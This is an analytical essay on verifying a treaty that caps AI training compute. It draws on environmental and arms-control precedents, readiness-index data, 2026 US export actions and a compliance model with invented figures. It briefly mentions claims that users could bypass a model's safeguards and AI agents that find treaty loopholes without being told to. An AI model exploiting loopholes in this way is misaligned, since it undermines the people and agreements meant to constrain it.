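These checks place very different demands on the inspected state, and a conditional treaty run by national institutes demands the most. In early 2025, Scholefield and colleagues listed AI safety institutes or similar bodies in only seven places: Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. A register of chip use demands less of governments because data centre operators keep the records, but officials still have to make them do it.

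Physical inspections need hardly any local expertise because visiting inspectors bring their own, so the state only has to provide access. Hardware checks move most of the work to chip manufacturers, much as the tanker rules moved it to shipyards and classification societies. Because the supply chain for AI chips is narrow, Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for secret data centres. Concentrating the chips in fewer countries would also reduce the number of governments that must cooperate.

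It is harder to say whether whistleblowing depends on state capacity or treaty design. An honest but poorly run state may lack courts that can protect whistleblowers, and a state hiding a violation won't want to protect them. In either case, protection would probably have to come from abroad.

Intelligence gathering is the only check that may work without the inspected state's competence or consent. But the state doing the watching needs a great deal of competence, which few countries have. Other governments also find secret evidence hard to check, whereas NOAA could publish its CFC-11 measurements for any scientist to examine.

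For most of the other methods, the obstacle is that states may be unwilling to let inspectors in. A treaty can discourage refusal by treating it as a breach or as a sign of one, as the nuclear non-proliferation rules do.

The checks would also have to work quickly. Finke estimates that the United States leads China in AI by around seven months, so evidence that took as long to appear as the CFC-11 findings did would be almost useless.

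### Is computing power a good thing to measure?

Computing power has one large advantage over the alternatives, which is that it depends on physical objects that somebody has to make, house and power. Scholefield and colleagues quote a description of it as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". More training computation also tends to produce more capable models, and a developer can estimate the amount before training starts. There is no standard measure of training data quality, and a model's design is hard to quantify. Dangerous abilities are closer to what governments care about, but they are difficult to predict.

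The main objection is that the link between computation and danger, which rests on observed trends, keeps changing as better methods let developers get the same abilities from less computation. Suppose, for illustration, that the amount needed halves every year. A treaty that starts with a cap of 10²⁵ operations would have to lower it to 1.25 × 10²⁴ after three years to hold abilities steady. In the earlier example, inspectors would then have to look for groups of 1,250 chips instead of 10,000, so the treaty would become more intrusive each year.

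Regular reviews of the threshold could help. Miotti and Wasil want the parties to meet in Geneva at least once a year to reconsider it, while other researchers suggest revising it every couple of months. Governments rarely move that fast. In 2025, the parties to the ozone treaty postponed a decision on feedstocks, even though the chemicals under discussion change far more slowly than AI.

Developers also improve models after the main training run and can use more computation when a model answers a question. Researchers disagree about whether a threshold should count either. A rule that ignored both might miss much of the progress, but including them would extend the rule to many more ordinary uses of AI.

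Compliance with a cap on computation would not show that a model is safe. A cap reduces risk only as long as computation remains a good proxy for dangerous abilities, whereas separate ballast tanks on oil tankers kept oil out of the water directly. A cap is probably still the best starting point for a treaty, because inspectors can count chips today but can't reliably measure the danger itself. They may be able to count chips without reading a company's code, but they usually have to enter the country and the building to do it.

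## What the record predicts for countries with different regulatory capacity

A treaty that capped AI training would require very different things of the United States, Malaysia and Liberia. A few states are home to companies that develop frontier AI, some host large data centres or handle the trade in advanced chips, and most mainly use other countries' systems. In the *Government AI Readiness Index 2025*, Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) expect a clearer divide between "model makers" and "model takers". Hosts need a third category, because inspectors would have to count chips where they are located. The roles overlap, since the United States has all three and the United Arab Emirates both hosts data centres and develops models.

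### What the capacity figures measure

The index scores 195 governments out of 100 on six aspects of AI readiness. The table gives three of them for eight countries.

| Country | Main role | Overall rank | AI infrastructure | Governance | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Developer | 1 | 91.8 | 82.5 | 78.3 |
| China | Developer | 8 | 78.4 | 91.1 | 77.3 |
| Singapore | Host | 7 | 74.5 | 78.3 | 76.4 |
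| United Arab Emirates | Host | 19 | 73.8 | 72.5 | 43.2 |
| Malaysia | Host | 38 | 60.5 | 78.5 | 38.3 |
| Kenya | User | 68 | 39.2 | 70.6 | 70.7 |
| Rwanda | User | 74 | 33.9 | 78.8 | 55.6 |
| Liberia | User | 189 | 27.1 | 3.5 | 13.9 |

The infrastructure score combines computing power with data and supporting technology, so it shows only roughly where the chips are. The governance score covers a government's principles for AI and how it promotes them, and Rwanda scores slightly higher than Singapore. On another measure, "policy capacity", Switzerland scores 39 and Ethiopia 49.5, presumably because the measure rewards national AI strategies. These scores are a poor guide to whether officials could stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

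The index is also a poor measure of countries' willingness to keep their commitments. Norway and Denmark tie for third place on governance, although Norway missed its nitrogen oxide ceiling and Denmark was late to decide who would supervise the EU's transparency rules. Iida and colleagues think China's rank is probably too low, because outsiders can see little of what its government does with AI.

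AI safety institutes are closer to what a treaty would need, but few governments have one, and counting them can be misleading. A blog post on veda.ng sensibly suggests looking at an institute's technical staff numbers, the money it has actually received, and whether it can legally restrict a model. The EU's AI Office has that power, while the British and American institutes don't. But in June 2026 the US government could do far more than its institute alone would suggest.

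### Developers: the American order and Chinese campaigns

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government testing of frontier models and ruled out a licensing system. Ten days later, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, as Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

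Before the order, Just Security had argued that courts would immediately block a permit system with no plausible basis in statute. The Commerce Department relied on export controls instead. Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review. The American government can therefore take a leading model off the market worldwide within hours, which is more than most environmental regulators could do to a polluter.

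The US government's technical ability is less clear. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive had told the White House that users might be able to bypass Fable's safeguards. Senior officials then spent about a day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the order gave no details of the security concern, and that other public models could find the same software flaws. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but the government published no evidence to settle the matter.

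The U.S. government has also intervened selectively. In late June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. By August, officials had a framework under which only closed American models with leading hacking abilities would be tested before release. It exempts American open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, according to Ramkumar (2026) in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*. The framework was still unpublished in October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes a series of interventions in individual companies without clear rules.

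Some critics doubt that safety was the main motive. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* points to the administration's long feud with Anthropic over military uses of its models. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites the same feud but accepts that the action may have been legitimate. Whatever the motive, other states would struggle to rely on an American promise to test models if they couldn't read the rules or see whom the government had exempted.

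China's record also suggests that ability isn't the main limit on enforcement. *State of AI Safety in China* (2025) describes China as enforcing its AI rules through selective, uneven campaigns that follow state and Communist Party priorities. China's response to the CFC-11 findings was also a campaign, and emissions fell quickly once the government made the problem a priority.

Local officials are another difficulty, because their careers depend partly on economic growth. During a national anti-smog campaign that began in 2013, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their industries. They stopped only when Beijing sent its own inspectors. A local government might similarly protect an AI company that brings it investment and prestige. Beijing could probably overrule it, but would first have to find out and decide the treaty mattered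 more than the company.

More evaluators would help both governments judge models. They would not make either government apply its rules evenly.

### Hosts: smuggled chips and rented ones

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, so enforcement also depends on the countries that chips pass through. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging they had lied to server suppliers about who would use the equipment. A minister said the servers might contain Nvidia chips and had gone on to Malaysia. Singapore ranks seventh in the readiness index, so a capable administration evidently doesn't prevent such schemes, though it helps prosecute them.

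Chinese companies could also rent chips in data centres abroad instead of smuggling them. An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Moonshot, a Chinese developer, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it entirely loses access to rented chips abroad, according to unnamed sources cited by The Business Times.

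The rule has some of the strengths of the tanker equipment rules. The host government has little to do, because companies are responsible for getting a licence. Violators also risk a large loss, since a data centre that can't buy American chips may have no good alternative. The weak point is detection, because a customer can rent computing power instead of smuggling in a server. Renting leaves no cargo to inspect at a border, and the customer may sign the contract through a subsidiary in a third country.

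Two weeks after the rule took effect, it was too early to know how well it worked. It is also an American rule, so its results will show how far hosts and their companies respond to American pressure, which may differ from how well they would keep their own promises. That pressure may also weaken. According to Iida and colleagues, China has put more than $140 billion of state money into its chip industry, and hosts could eventually buy Chinese chips instead.

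The UAE has money and political attention to devote to AI. It plans a single authority for public data and AI, as Aldane reports in *UAE creates dedicated AI and data authority*. But the authority is meant to help the government use AI, and officials who are good at that won't necessarily ask who is renting the country's chips.

### Users: shared evaluators and money

Most countries have no frontier developer and few large data centres, so a cap on training would require almost nothing of them. They would find it harder to meet duties to report serious incidents or to check the models their ministries use.

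These governments often use AI before they have rules for it. The World Bank's *How are governments using AI?* draws on a survey of 60 economies and finds that officials' access to AI is outpacing formal guidance. According to Iida and colleagues, 13 countries in sub-Saharan Africa promise in their AI strategies to monitor risks, but only four explain in detail how to assess those risks. Kenya is the region's only member of the international network of AI safety institutes.

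Shared evaluators could supply much of the capacity that some countries lack. An institute in one country can test a model once and send the results to fifty others, whereas a wildlife inspector can check only one border at a time. Each government would still need a few officials who understood the results and had the legal power to act on them. A foreign institute can't provide that power, and several parties to the wildlife convention took decades to pass the laws it required.

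The evidence on funding is less encouraging. In *Regime design and cooperation*, Castro (2013) used expert ratings of 23 environmental regimes to test how treating groups of countries differently affects compliance. Paying countries for the costs of complying did not improve compliance, and in one model it was associated with worse compliance. Having separate categories of members did help, raising the likelihood of compliance by 15% for a typical agreement and by 24% on average across all agreements.

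The result for payments rests on only 66 observations, and donors may pay most where compliance is hardest, which would make payments look less effective than they are. The result also conflicts with the ozone treaty's experience in Russia, where factories closed once donors paid. Castro's result for categories comes with some weak evidence that agreements with separate categories did less to solve the problem, perhaps because they demanded less of some members.

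Less demanding duties are probably an acceptable compromise for states that only use AI, since these states contribute little to the risk. Lighter duties for states that host AI development would be a mistake, because developers could move their work there.

### Three invented states

Suppose a treaty caps training runs and requires each member to know who is using large groups of chips on its territory and to report serious incidents. The table applies the two-part test, including the option of leaving. A state complies if k ≥ r and c is at most p × s and at most x. All the figures are invented.

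| | Developer | Host | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified staff (k) | 400 | 60 | 5 |
| Staff required (r) | 250 | 40 | 20 |
| Net cost of complying (c) | $30 billion | $2 billion | $10 million |
| Chance of detection (p) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Loss if detected (s) | $40 billion | $10 billion | $100 million |
| Expected penalty (p × s) | $20 billion | $1 billion | $30 million |
| Loss from leaving (x) | $25 billion | $6 billion | $50 million |
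| Able to comply? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Willing to comply? | No | No | Yes |

None of the three complies at first. The next table shows what happens if other governments improve one thing at a time.

| Change | Developer | Host | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four times as many staff | Still unwilling | Still unwilling | Complies |
| Three times the chance of detection (at most 1) | Leaves | Complies | Still unable |
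| Three times the loss if detected | Leaves | Complies | Still unable |
| All three changes | Leaves | Complies | Complies |

The user needs either 15 more people or shared evaluators who reduce the staff it needs from 20 to 5. The host has enough staff but expects a violation to go undetected. It becomes willing to comply once the chance of detection reaches 0.2, because its expected loss from a violation (0.2 × $10 billion) then equals the $2 billion it would lose by complying.

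None of these changes would make the developer comply. Perfect detection would raise its expected penalty to $40 billion, but leaving the treaty would cost it only $25 billion, while complying would cost $30 billion. The other members could make leaving more expensive, for example by refusing to trade in chips with states outside the treaty. For the developer to comply, they would have to raise both the loss from leaving and the expected penalty to at least $30 billion.

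Alternatively, they could lower the cost of complying. Much of that $30 billion cost might come from the developer's fear that a rival would keep training. If reliable checks on the rival cut the cost to $8 billion, the developer would comply under the original penalties. Better detection can therefore matter a great deal to a developer, mainly because it reveals what the rival is doing.

Real governments won't know these figures precisely, and may disagree most about c. If complying cost the developer only $19 billion, the developer would comply from the start.

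### Where the environmental comparison is weak

The environmental cases involved many more actors than frontier AI does. Having few developers makes monitoring easier, much as having few shipyards helped the tanker rules. But it also makes each government's cooperation more important. The ozone treaty could succeed even though Russia complied late, whereas a cap on AI training would achieve little without both the United States and China.

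AI also changes faster than treaties usually do. The stricter limits on oil discharges took nine years to come into effect, and an AI threshold that took as long would be useless by then.

Military value is a more serious problem. Few governments feared that giving up CFCs would leave them vulnerable to a rival. In the worked example, suppose that checks on the rival have cut the developer's cost of complying to $8 billion, but its generals value the forbidden training run at another $15 billion. The total cost is then $23 billion, and the chance of detection has to rise from 0.5 to 0.575 to keep the developer compliant. The generals are also likely to resist the inspections that could raise the chance of detection.

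Finally, models can be copied. Anthropic could switch off Fable and Mythos because they ran on servers it controlled. A developer loses that control once it publishes a model's weights, as Khawam points out, and no later order can recall every copy. The American framework exempts open-weight models from testing, even though mistakes with these models are the hardest to correct. Copying also makes it harder to distinguish developers from users, since a state with modest computing power can adapt a model that it could never have trained.

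The first two differences make the environmental record a less precise guide to AI commitments, but AI's military value and the ease of copying models make it too optimistic. Because models can be copied, a state that complies fully from the day it joins may still be unable to recall a model released the week before.

### Is arms control a better guide?

Many people would look to arms control instead, because it involves a few powerful states that fear one another's secret advantages. Its negotiators have long had to balance inspection against secrecy, and *Treaty-Following AI* lists the same tension among the main obstacles to agreements on advanced AI. States have also accepted deep limits on weapons they valued, as in the treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles.

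These are good reasons to prefer the arms control record for questions about what the American and Chinese governments will let each other see. But private companies build most frontier AI and sell it to millions of customers, so a promise to limit it is more like a promise to regulate power stations than one to scrap missiles. Arms control also doesn't have a clearly better record, since Hoffman and colleagues found that security treaties had no measurable effect on average.

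International inspectors visit Chinese civil nuclear sites and work alongside national agencies, even though those agencies are part of ministries that the Communist Party leads. This suggests that a treaty could work with a national regulator that lacks political independence, if outsiders can verify its work. The example is less reassuring about military projects, which civil inspections don't cover.

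*Treaty-Following AI* makes a proposal that has no close parallel in either field. It suggests that states build AI agents that carry out orders except where doing so would break a particular treaty. Like a tanker with separate ballast tanks, such an agent would make some violations difficult, whatever its operator wanted. This design might also guard against agents that find loopholes without being told to. But other states would still need a way to inspect whether a government was using these agents and had no others.

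### Predictions

The evidence suggests that compliance will depend on willingness in developer countries, on detection in host countries, and on staff and legal powers in user countries. The predictions below test parts of this view, and their probabilities are rough judgements. If the United States or China admitted foreign inspectors by the end of 2027, that would be strong evidence that developer countries' willingness can change much faster than the environmental record implies.

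| Prediction | Probability | What would prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027, the US government will again delay, restrict or withdraw an American company's model | 85% | No new case becomes public |
| By the end of 2027, neither the United States nor China will have let foreign inspectors count chips in a private data centre under an international agreement | 95% | Either country admits them |
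| By the end of 2027, US authorities will publicly accuse a company of breaking the November 2026 rule through a data centre in a third country | 70% | They make no such accusation |
| On 2 December 2027, at least one of the EU's 13 most capable governments, by the World Bank's indicator, will have no authority with legal powers over high-risk AI | 70% | All 13 have one |
| If a treaty gives poorer user states shared evaluators, the share of them that file their first reports on time will be within 10 percentage points of the share among richer members | 60% | The gap is larger |
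| If a developer state abandons a binding limit on AI, it will withdraw or reinterpret the terms before anyone exposes a secret violation | 65% | Others expose a secret violation first |
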